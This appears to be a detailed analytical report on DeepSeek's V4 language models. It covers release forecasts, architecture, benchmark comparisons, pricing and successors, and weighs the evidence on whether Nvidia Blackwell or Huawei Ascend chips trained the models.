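Before the release, journalists and bloggers made five main forecasts about what V4 would be. Two were right, two partly right and one wrong.

| Forecast | First traceable source | V4 as released | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a trillion parameters | None; in March, Reuters credited Chinese media in general | 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro) and 284 billion (V4-Flash) | Right order of magnitude for V4-Pro |
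| Generates images and video | Financial Times, late February, from unnamed sources | Text only | Wrong |
| Context window of a million tokens | None for the figure; The Information reported progress with long prompts on 9 January | A million tokens in both models | Right |
| Low price | None | $3.48 (V4-Pro) and $0.28 (V4-Flash) per million output tokens | Right |
| Better at coding than Claude and GPT | The Information, 9 January, from two unnamed people | Ahead in contest problems, level or behind in larger software tasks | Partly right |

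The coding forecast has the clearest origin. It came from The Information's two sources with "direct knowledge of the plan", who described tests that DeepSeek employees had run on the company's internal benchmarks. According to CGTN's summary, the same article reported a breakthrough in handling "extremely long coding prompts", but the summary doesn't give their length.

The figure of a million tokens appeared soon afterwards in *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl. The post derived the figure from Engram, a technique that DeepSeek had published on 13 January, and did not attribute it to anyone at DeepSeek. It also predicted that V4 would be cheap to run, because DeepSeek's earlier models had been. Both extrapolations were correct.

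The trillion-parameter forecast was also a reasonable guess, since the Chinese company Moonshot already had an open model of about that size. The forecast of images and video, which Digital Watch relayed from the Financial Times, was the most specific of the five and the only one that was simply wrong.

### Techniques from DeepSeek's earlier papers

In the months before the release, DeepSeek published papers on two techniques that were obvious candidates for V4: manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) and Engram. V4 uses mHC but not Engram.

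mHC changes how information passes between the layers of a model. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running state, which is a list of numbers for each token. Hyper-connections, an older idea, keep several of these lists side by side and mix them at every layer. V4 has four. DeepSeek's technical report gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $X_l$ holds the four lists before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the layer. $A_l$ combines the lists into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the old lists together.

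The mixing can make training unstable. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and if each one enlarged the numbers by 10%, they would grow more than 300-fold. DeepSeek found that plain hyper-connections often caused numerical instability when it stacked many layers.

mHC prevents this by requiring that $B_l$ have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns add up to 1. Each new list is then a weighted average of the old ones, so the mixing can't enlarge the signal overall. Multiplying any number of such matrices gives another matrix of the same kind, so the guarantee holds however many layers there are. To produce $B_l$, the model exponentiates the entries of an unrestricted matrix, which makes them positive, and then rescales the columns and rows in turn 20 times.

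Engram gives a model a large table of learned entries for short runs of tokens, so it can look up common names and phrases instead of working them out in its layers. Introl stated as fact that V4 would include Engram. In the technical report, DeepSeek mentions such modules only as something to explore in future models, citing the Engram paper. V4's long context window comes from a new attention mechanism instead.

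### The two models

Both V4 models are mixture-of-experts models with open weights under the MIT licence. The prices in the table come from Gordon (2026), *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, the download sizes from Willison's launch-day post, and the other figures from the technical report.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
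| Parameters active per token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 256, plus 1 that every token uses | 384, plus 1 that every token uses |
| Experts chosen per token | 6 | 6 |
| Pre-training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Download size | 160 GB | 865 GB |
| Launch price per million output tokens | $0.28 | $3.48 |

Willison thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model yet, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (1.1 trillion parameters) and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 (754 billion). Its context window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, was also unusually large for a Chinese model. Song reports in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system* that most others had windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The company's statement, quoted by Muller (2026) in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, promises a context of "one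 million words", but the limit is in tokens.

V4-Pro's extra size helps mainly with factual knowledge. With both models reasoning at maximum effort, V4-Pro correctly answered 57.9% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, while V4-Flash answered 34.1%. They scored almost the same on problems from a February 2026 mathematics contest, at 95.2% and 94.8%. Reasoning effort mattered far more than size on those problems. V4-Pro solved only 31.7% of them with its reasoning switched off.

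DeepSeek changed its post-training for V4. It first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. It then trained a single model to imitate them all, using a method called on-policy distillation. The single model writes its own answers, and at each token, training reduces the difference between the probabilities that this model and the relevant specialist assign to every possible next token. Training on the model's own answers corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

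DeepSeek reports "notable instability challenges" during pre-training, in which the model's error suddenly jumped. Going back to an earlier version of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the process of choosing experts seemed to make worse. It found two remedies that worked, though it says it doesn't fully understand why. It chose experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters whenever a jump occurred, and it capped certain values at 10.

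### Why V4 handled only text

The best account of the missing image and video features comes from Zhou Xinyu's 36Kr article, which ChinaTalk translated. Zhou wrote that DeepSeek had postponed training for multimodal generation mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. If so, DeepSeek had presumably planned this work, and the Financial Times's sources may have been describing a plan that later changed. Zhou, however, called the expectation of a multimodal V4 "outside speculation".

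The shortage of computing power is plausible, since DeepSeek complained of one at launch, but the shortage of cash is less certain. Insiders told 36Kr that DeepSeek began seeking outside investors in mid-April because it needed money to train larger models and keep its staff. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek "isn't short of cash" and, citing the Financial Times, that it was raising money to stop rivals from poaching its researchers.

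DeepSeek said in the technical report that it was working on multimodal abilities. It released an experimental version of V4-Flash with vision on 21 August, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September with what DeepSeek (2026) calls "native visual understanding", meaning it can interpret images as well as text. The V4.1-Flash announcement doesn't mention producing images or video, which the Financial Times had forecast V4 would do.

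### How V4 handles a million tokens

In ordinary attention, a model stores an entry in the KV cache for every token at every layer. To produce a new token, each layer compares the current token with all the stored entries and takes a weighted average of them, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. After a million tokens, each layer holds a million entries and reads all of them for every new token. V3.2 reduced the reading by selecting only some of the entries, but it still stored all of them.

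V4 stores fewer entries. It uses two kinds of attention, which alternate from layer to layer after the first two layers. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) works as follows:

1. The layer merges every $m$ tokens into one entry. In both V4 models $m$ is 4, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens. It also draws on the previous four tokens, so that neighbouring entries overlap and less is lost at the boundaries.
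2. A small, cheap scoring network, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, rates how relevant each of the 250,000 entries is to the current token.
3. The layer keeps the $k$ entries with the highest scores. In V4-Pro $k$ is 1,024 and in V4-Flash it is 512.
4. The layer carries out full attention on those entries only.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. A million tokens become 7,812 complete entries, few enough for the layer to attend to them all, so HCA needs no indexer. CSA can pick out details but skips most of the text, while HCA covers the whole text coarsely.

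Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. Recent tokens usually matter most, and a token can't read the compressed entry for its own block, because that entry would include later tokens.

| After a million tokens | CSA in V4-Pro | CSA in V4-Flash | HCA in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens merged per entry | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| Compressed entries stored | 250,000 | 250,000 | 7,812 |
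| Compressed entries read for each new token | 1,024 | 512 | 7,812 |
| Recent tokens read uncompressed | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Total read for each new token | 1,152 | 640 | 7,940 |

A CSA layer in V4-Pro therefore reads about 0.4% of its compressed entries in full. The indexer still scores all 250,000, so the work grows with the length of the text, but each score takes much less computation than full attention.

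DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation that V3.2 needs for each new token and 10% of the KV cache. For V4-Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. A rough calculation gives a similar cache figure for V4-Pro. About 30 of its 61 layers use CSA and the others use HCA, so it stores about 7.7 million compressed entries in all. That is 13% of the 61 million it would store with one entry per token in each layer. V4's entries are presumably also smaller, which would explain the remaining difference.

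With a tenth of the cache per user, the same memory can hold about ten times as many long conversations, which is valuable to a company short of good chips. The savings shrink as the text gets shorter, and on short questions V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters per token, up from 37 billion.

Compression could also make a model worse at finding details in long texts. DeepSeek tested this with MRCR, in which a model must retrieve particular passages from a long conversation. V4's results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined visibly. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. The three models ranked in the same order on CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. Hugging Face called V4's benchmark scores "competitive, but not SOTA" (state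 of the art), and considered efficient handling of long contexts the model's real innovation.

DeepSeek concedes that the design is "relatively complex" because, to reduce risk, it kept many components it had already tested. It planned to simplify the architecture in later models.

### How good V4 was at release

In the launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) described V4 as having "performance rivaling the world's top closed-source models". But the technical report says that V4-Pro's reasoning fell "marginally short" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that DeepSeek was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.

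The announcement also claimed the lead among open models in agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software over many steps. The technical report supports this only in part. V4-Pro beat Kimi K2.6 by 67.9% to 66.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, it scored 55.4%, behind Kimi K2.6 (58.6%) and GLM-5.1 (58.4%).

The report also allows a partial check of The Information's coding forecast. V4-Pro beat the Claude and GPT models on contest problems. But on 30 programming tasks from the work of DeepSeek's own engineers, V4-Pro solved 67% and Claude Opus 4.5, the best Claude model available in January, solved 70%, a difference of one task. DeepSeek may have used other internal tests in January.

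The most thorough outside evaluation came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. On 1 May, CAISI reported that V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about 8 months behind the frontier. It judged V4-Pro similar to GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's published scores would have put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old.

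The table compares V4-Pro with Opus 4.6 in both sets of results.

| Benchmark | Task | Reported by | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | DeepSeek | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line jobs | DeepSeek | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | DeepSeek | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | CAISI | 90% | 91% |
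| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | CAISI | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | CAISI | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | CAISI | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | CAISI | 32% | 46% |

CAISI combined its benchmark results using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The model solves the task with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of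 solving a task.

V4-Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week as V4, scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI and DeepSeek report nearly the same score for V4 on GPQA Diamond, which CAISI used to check that it was running the model correctly. V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or V4 may have learned the style of popular public tests better than the underlying skills. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them use tasks that are not public, so those tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data.

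CAISI's figure is probably the better measure of general ability, but it isn't exact. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and two of V4's weakest results were in hacking and abstract puzzles, which were each tested with a single benchmark. CAISI also limited how many tokens a model could use on longer tasks, which may have held back a model that reasons at length. In mathematics, V4-Pro scored 96 to 97% on all three tests, slightly above Opus 4.6. To someone who mainly wanted help with mathematics or science, V4 would have seemed much less than 8 months behind.

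### Disappointment and praise

Many observers had hoped for another R1. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) said that V4 had "landed flat", since it clearly trailed the leading US models and did not obviously beat its best Chinese rivals. DeepSeek's own scores against Kimi and GLM support the second point. Trivium China still saw V4 as progress, because other Chinese labs could copy its methods for getting more from scarce computing power.

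ChinaTalk felt that V4 was more than 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. It also translated reviews by two Chinese testers. BusinessAlert found V4 too weak to lead real programming projects and too slow to carry out instructions from a better model, but cheap enough to tolerate. A blogger who calls himself Large Model Observer was more positive. He found that V4's knowledge covered even obscure areas of programming and that it made few things up in long projects, but that it sometimes missed requirements and designed plain interfaces.

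DeepSeek's staff were more enthusiastic. The company asked 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding whether it was ready to be their main coding model. 52% said yes and another 39% leaned towards yes. They also reported that the model made trivial mistakes and misread instructions. DeepSeek's staff are not neutral judges of their own model, but their complaints resemble those of the outside testers.

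Willison's summary was "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Much of the favourable coverage rested on that second half.

### Launch prices

V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about a ninth of the $30 that Gordon gives for OpenAI and a seventh of the $25 for Anthropic. Its price was much closer to those of other Chinese models. Kimi cost $4, and ChinaTalk compared leading Chinese open models and found DeepSeek's prices competitive but "not an obvious standout".

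The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. CAISI therefore compared what V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, cost on tasks that both had solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Its output tokens cost less than GPT-5.4 mini's ($3.48 against $4.50 per million), but its uncached input tokens cost more than twice as much ($1.74 against $0.75).

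V4-Pro was far cheaper than the best American models, which performed better, and usually somewhat cheaper than American models that performed about as well. V4-Flash was cheaper still, at $0.28 per million output tokens.

### V4 after the newer models

V4-Pro was DeepSeek's top model for less than five months. DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Flash on 31 July and of V4-Pro on 13 August, then surpassed both with V4.1-Flash on 10 September. The new model has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro, and uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek says the model's KV cache needs a quarter of the chip memory that the previous generation's did.

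DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash had beaten V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties, and announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro. From 14 September it redirected V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, which it planned to do until V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone who has downloaded V4-Pro can still run it.

Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the new model's price as $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and double that at peak times. That is well below V4-Pro's launch price but two to four times V4-Flash's. The new model's published benchmark scores beat those of newer American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The early outside evidence Franzen collected suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability, much as early evidence had for V4.

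V4-Pro's standing among Chinese models has also become less certain. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, now lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released on 16 June.

V4.1-Pro may have been close to release in November. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the developer of LobeHub, an AI client, tested the model DeepSeek was then serving as V4-Pro. It passed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version, which 快科技 took as a sign that DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.1-Pro. But DeepSeek had said it would answer requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, so the developer may have tested V4.1-Flash instead.

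## Which chips DeepSeek used to train V4

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it trained V4 on. In February 2026, a US official alleged that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred from China. In April, Huawei said V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips. Both claims could be true, because a developer can run different stages of training on different chips. The best evidence so far suggests DeepSeek began pre-training both V4 models on Blackwell chips.

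### The US allegation

A senior Trump administration official told Reuters on Monday 23 February, two days before the agency's story about early access, that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. According to *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official also said that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical signs of this, and that the chips were "likely clustered" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the US government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

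Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department, which oversees the export rules, did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

Reuters described the official's remarks as the US government's confirmation of an earlier report in The Information, which said that DeepSeek had smuggled chips into China to train its next model. Confirmation is a strong term for the remarks of one unnamed official who offered no evidence. Nvidia had been sceptical of the earlier report, saying in December 2025 that smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it would pursue any tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

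The early-access story of 25 February added that DeepSeek planned to credit Huawei's chips for the training, but it was slightly more cautious than the first story. The Standard's copy says that DeepSeek "may seek to" remove the signs of American chips, where the first story said it would, and gives the cluster's location only as mainland China. The reporters may simply have chosen different words.

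The official may have had a political motive. Washington was debating whether to sell advanced chips to China, and opponents of the sales immediately used the allegation to support their case. Chris McGuire, a former White House official under President Biden, told Reuters that it showed why exporting any AI chips to China was "so dangerous". Saif Khan, another former Biden official, said that reliance on smuggled Blackwells revealed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese chips. The allegation could still be true, but the possible motive is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the official.

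No US agency seems to have announced a penalty or published a finding against DeepSeek over V4's training, but the government has taken general measures on Chinese access to AI chips. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported new guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from acquiring the chips through overseas subsidiaries. In November, the Commerce Department issued a further rule, covered in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

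There is good evidence that restricted Nvidia chips reach China in large numbers. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of these chips have ended up there. They cite trade statistics in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. But average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit in Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures suggest that many of the servers contain AI chips.

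In late November, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre had a rack of Nvidia's GB300s, among the most powerful Blackwell chips. None of this shows which chips DeepSeek had, but it makes the allegation easier to believe. A cluster of 2,500 Blackwells, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, would use about 0.3% of the 1.5 gigawatts.

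### Traces of Blackwell in the weights

The first public technical evidence came in November, when Will DePue published the analysis for Unemployment Labs that found traces of Blackwell in V4. The analysis relies on the random numbers a model starts with.

Before training, software fills the model with random values generated from a number called a seed. The chip's processor cores share this work, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of values on chips with different numbers of cores. Training changes the values but leaves a faint trace of the original ones. DePue recovered this trace from the published weights and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced it.

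V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, which fits Nvidia's B200 and B300. V4-Pro matched one with 152 cores, which fits the GB200 and GB300. All four are Blackwell chips. V3 matched the older Hopper generation, as expected from DeepSeek's disclosure that it trained V3 on H800s.

Unemployment Labs calculated that the best match produced by chance in a search this large would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. It identified six Chinese models, including both V4 models, as having started on Blackwell, and the strongest match for each was at least 49 standard deviations above. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

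The evidence is slightly stronger for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro. DePue reproduced V4-Flash's match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured AMD hardware. According to the analysis, AMD hardware is very unlikely for V4-Pro.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the findings "strong evidence" that the labs trained on Blackwell, but they are strong evidence only of where training started. DeepSeek could in principle have created the model's initial values on a few Blackwell chips and then moved it to other hardware, though it would have had little reason to, since training software normally creates those values on the chips that train the model. DeepSeek could also have changed chips partway through training.

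The fingerprint cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. ICT Business noted that Chinese developers also use advanced chips in data centres outside China, and DeepSeek may have done the same. The analysis therefore supports the official's claim about Blackwell, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia or The Information's report of smuggling. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American chips, it did not remove this fingerprint.

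### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it used to train V4, as The Standard (2026) reported on the day of release. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 does give the number of training tokens, the learning rates and the batch size, which reached 94.4 million tokens for V4-Pro. For V3, DeepSeek had disclosed a cluster of 2,048 chips.

Most of the clues in the technical report point to Nvidia. DeepSeek built V4's training framework on V3's, which ran on Nvidia chips. It also made its attention kernels give identical results every time during the backward pass, a step that happens only in training and calculates corrections to the parameters. It did this by giving each "SM" its own buffer. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processor core. DeepSeek also checked kernels written in TileLang, a programming language that can target several makers'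 chips, against versions written by hand in Nvidia's CUDA.

The number format is another clue. DeepSeek says it could reuse its "existing FP8 training framework" without modification for post-training. The 910C lacks FP8, so it could not have run that framework without changes, and the 950 chips arrived too late for most of the work.

In its report, DeepSeek says it tested a kernel for expert parallelism on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and found that the kernel sped up general inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times. The tests show that DeepSeek was running parts of V4 on Ascend chips before the launch, but not that it was pre-training on them.

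ChinaTalk concluded in April that V4 "was still trained on Nvidia chips", although its introduction said only that the model "probably" relied on them. "Probably" fit the evidence at that time better. ChinaTalk also quoted a Chinese blogger, Digital Life Kha'Zix, who had read the technical report and reached the same view. It assumed that DeepSeek was limited to old Hopper chips, and seems to have been wrong about the generation, though right that Nvidia made the chips.

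DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them, according to *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*, a Reuters story from the launch. DeepSeek may have been referring only to its earlier models.

### Huawei's claim about V4-Flash

According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei told Reuters a few hours after the release that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, but did not say which part. Quartz (2026) noted that the split between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips was unknown, and DeepSeek does not seem to have explained it since.

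Huawei claimed that its Ascend chips were used for part of the smaller model's training. It relied on DeepSeek to show what its chips could do, so it had a strong commercial reason to claim as much as it truthfully could. If Ascend chips had pre-trained V4-Pro, DeepSeek's flagship, Huawei would almost certainly have said so.

Post-training is the most likely candidate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each problem, other software or another model scores them, and training then makes the better answers more likely. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, which Cunningham (2026) wrote with the newsletter Tech Buzz China, modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers. Generating answers is inference, which separate copies of the model can do without constantly exchanging data.

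V4's post-training included a lot of this work, both in training the specialist models and in the distillation that followed. Chips that could serve V4-Flash to users could also have been used to generate the answers, make synthetic training data and test unfinished versions of the model. Later, a group that included Huawei reported post-training V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of the older 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

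Cunningham concludes that Huawei's chips could plausibly have handled much of DeepSeek's post-training, but that the public evidence does not establish that they pre-trained V4. DeepSeek's reported plans fit this reading. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, describes the next model as a chance to extend the partnership from inference to full training, which would not be much of an extension if Ascend chips had already pre-trained V4.

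### How much computing V4 needed

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token. Two of them are the same multiplication and addition as in inference. The backward pass takes about four more, two to send the error back through the layer and two to work out how the parameter should change. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the total is

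$$C \approx 6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴, or roughly a quarter as much.

Suppose a chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30% of it. Cunningham uses the same percentage, which Huawei reported for training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend processors. V4-Pro would then require

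$$\frac{9.7 \times 10^{24}}{0.3 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \approx 374{,}000 \text{ chip-days}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. On 16,000 chips the run would take 23 days. That is about the number of Huawei chips DeepSeek had in July, according to a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors.

The table repeats the calculation with the peak speeds of real chips. It uses FP8 speeds except for the 910C, where the figure is for 16-bit numbers. The cluster size of 2,048 is what DeepSeek disclosed for V3, and 2,250 is the middle of Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro.

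| Chip | Peak (PFLOPS) | Chip-days for V4-Pro at 30% of peak | Example cluster | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 480,000 | 16,000 | 30 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.80 | 468,000 | 16,000 | 29 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 187,000 | 2,048 | 91 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 5.0 | 75,000 | 2,250 | 33 |

These times are probably too short, especially for Nvidia's chips. A chip usually achieves a smaller share of its peak speed in FP8 than in 16-bit formats, because some of the work runs no faster at lower precision. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, which implies a lower speed per chip. Its full range is 750 to 6,000 chips. At the price it uses, about $70,000 per chip, 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would cost $140 million to $175 million.

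The formula also leaves out attention calculations, failed attempts and the experiments before the final run. Cunningham suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. On that basis, the whole V4-Pro project could have occupied the hypothetical 16,000 chips for four months or more.

Even so, a leading Chinese lab could plausibly use clusters like these, whichever company made the chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan seems to have completed a training run of almost exactly this size without Nvidia chips. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that this took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the figure for V4-Pro, and judges Meituan's account technically feasible. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat's weights. The number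 of operations therefore doesn't show who made the chips that trained V4.

### Why reliability and dates matter more

Hardware failures disrupt pre-training much more than inference. If a chip fails while serving users, the operator can send their requests to other chips. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results at every step, so one failed or slow chip can hold up all the others. After a serious failure, the operator has to return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

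A lab that makes up for slower chips by using more of them has a harder job keeping the system running, because more chips mean more failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 16,000 would have a failure about every 2.7 hours, and one of 2,250 about every 19 hours. If each failure set training back an hour, the larger cluster would lose more than a third of its time and the smaller one about 5%. Real failure rates vary, and good software can reduce the loss.

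Cunningham allows for such losses by assuming that a large Ascend cluster makes progress for only 40 to 75% of the elapsed time. That would lengthen the 23-day run to between 31 and 58 days. After these and other losses, Cunningham estimates that one GB300 trains 8 to 10 times as fast as a 910C or 950DT, although it is only about five times as fast in raw arithmetic. Matching 2,000 to 2,500 GB300s would then take 16,000 to 25,000 Ascend chips.

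That would still be possible, as LongCat suggests. But DeepSeek had a bad experience training on Huawei's chips in 2025, and it had a working framework for Nvidia's. With V4 late, trying Huawei's chips again for the most expensive part of the job would have been a considerable risk.

The dates make it even less likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's newer chips. DeepSeek employees were comparing V4 with American models by early January 2026, and Huawei had a copy by late February. Mass production of the Ascend 950PR was due to begin only in April, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, according to *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026), a Reuters story. The 950DT, the version Huawei designed for training, was not due until the last quarter. DeepSeek may have had some early samples of the 950 chips, but it could hardly have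 had the thousands it needed.

The older 910C was available in time but would have required a different training setup. DeepSeek could have used it for the part of V4-Flash's training that Huawei described, particularly for generating answers, since the company had already served its models on 910Cs, as Cunningham notes.

### The claims and their status

In the table, "established" means that the public evidence is strong, even if DeepSeek has not confirmed the claim.

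| Claim | Who made it | Their interest | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips | Unnamed US official | The administration was debating chip sales to China | Established for the start of training, unknown for the rest |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | The same official | The same | Unknown |
| DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips | The same official | The same | Unknown, though one trace survived |
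| DeepSeek planned to credit Huawei for the training | The same official | The same | Unknown, but DeepSeek does not seem to have done so |
| DeepSeek smuggled chips into China to train its next model | The Information | A news outlet with an exclusive story | Disputed, since Nvidia called smuggling "far-fetched" |
| V4's weights began on Blackwell chips | Unemployment Labs | Publicity for a new method | Established, though by a single analysis |
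| Huawei's chips did part of V4-Flash's training | Huawei | Selling Ascend chips | Plausible, but the stage and share are unknown |
| V4's training still relied on Nvidia | ChinaTalk | No obvious stake | Established for the start of training |
| Public evidence does not show that Huawei's chips pre-trained V4 | Cunningham | No obvious stake | Established |

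## How V4 was adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips

V4 ran on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release, whatever chips DeepSeek had used to train it. To prepare for this, DeepSeek designed a new kernel for the expert layers and tested it on Ascend, and it wrote most of V4's other kernels in a language that isn't tied to one chipmaker. Huawei's engineers had to get the model running on three generations of hardware, the older two of which have no circuits for the number formats V4 uses.

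### One kernel for the expert layers

An expert layer handles each batch of tokens in four stages. In the first, called dispatch, each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. The experts then do two rounds of matrix multiplication, Linear-1 and Linear-2. The last stage, combine, returns the results to the chips the tokens came from. Dispatch and combine use the links between chips, while the multiplications use the arithmetic units, so if the stages run strictly in order, one or the other is idle at any given time.

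DeepSeek timed the stages and found that communication takes less time in total than computation, so in principle all the communication could happen while the arithmetic units are busy. But an expert can't start on a token before it arrives, or send back a result before computing it.

DeepSeek solved this by splitting the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. The chip starts computing a wave as soon as all of that wave's tokens have arrived. While it computes, the tokens for the next wave arrive and the results of the previous one are sent out. A single fused kernel, MegaMoE, runs the whole sequence.

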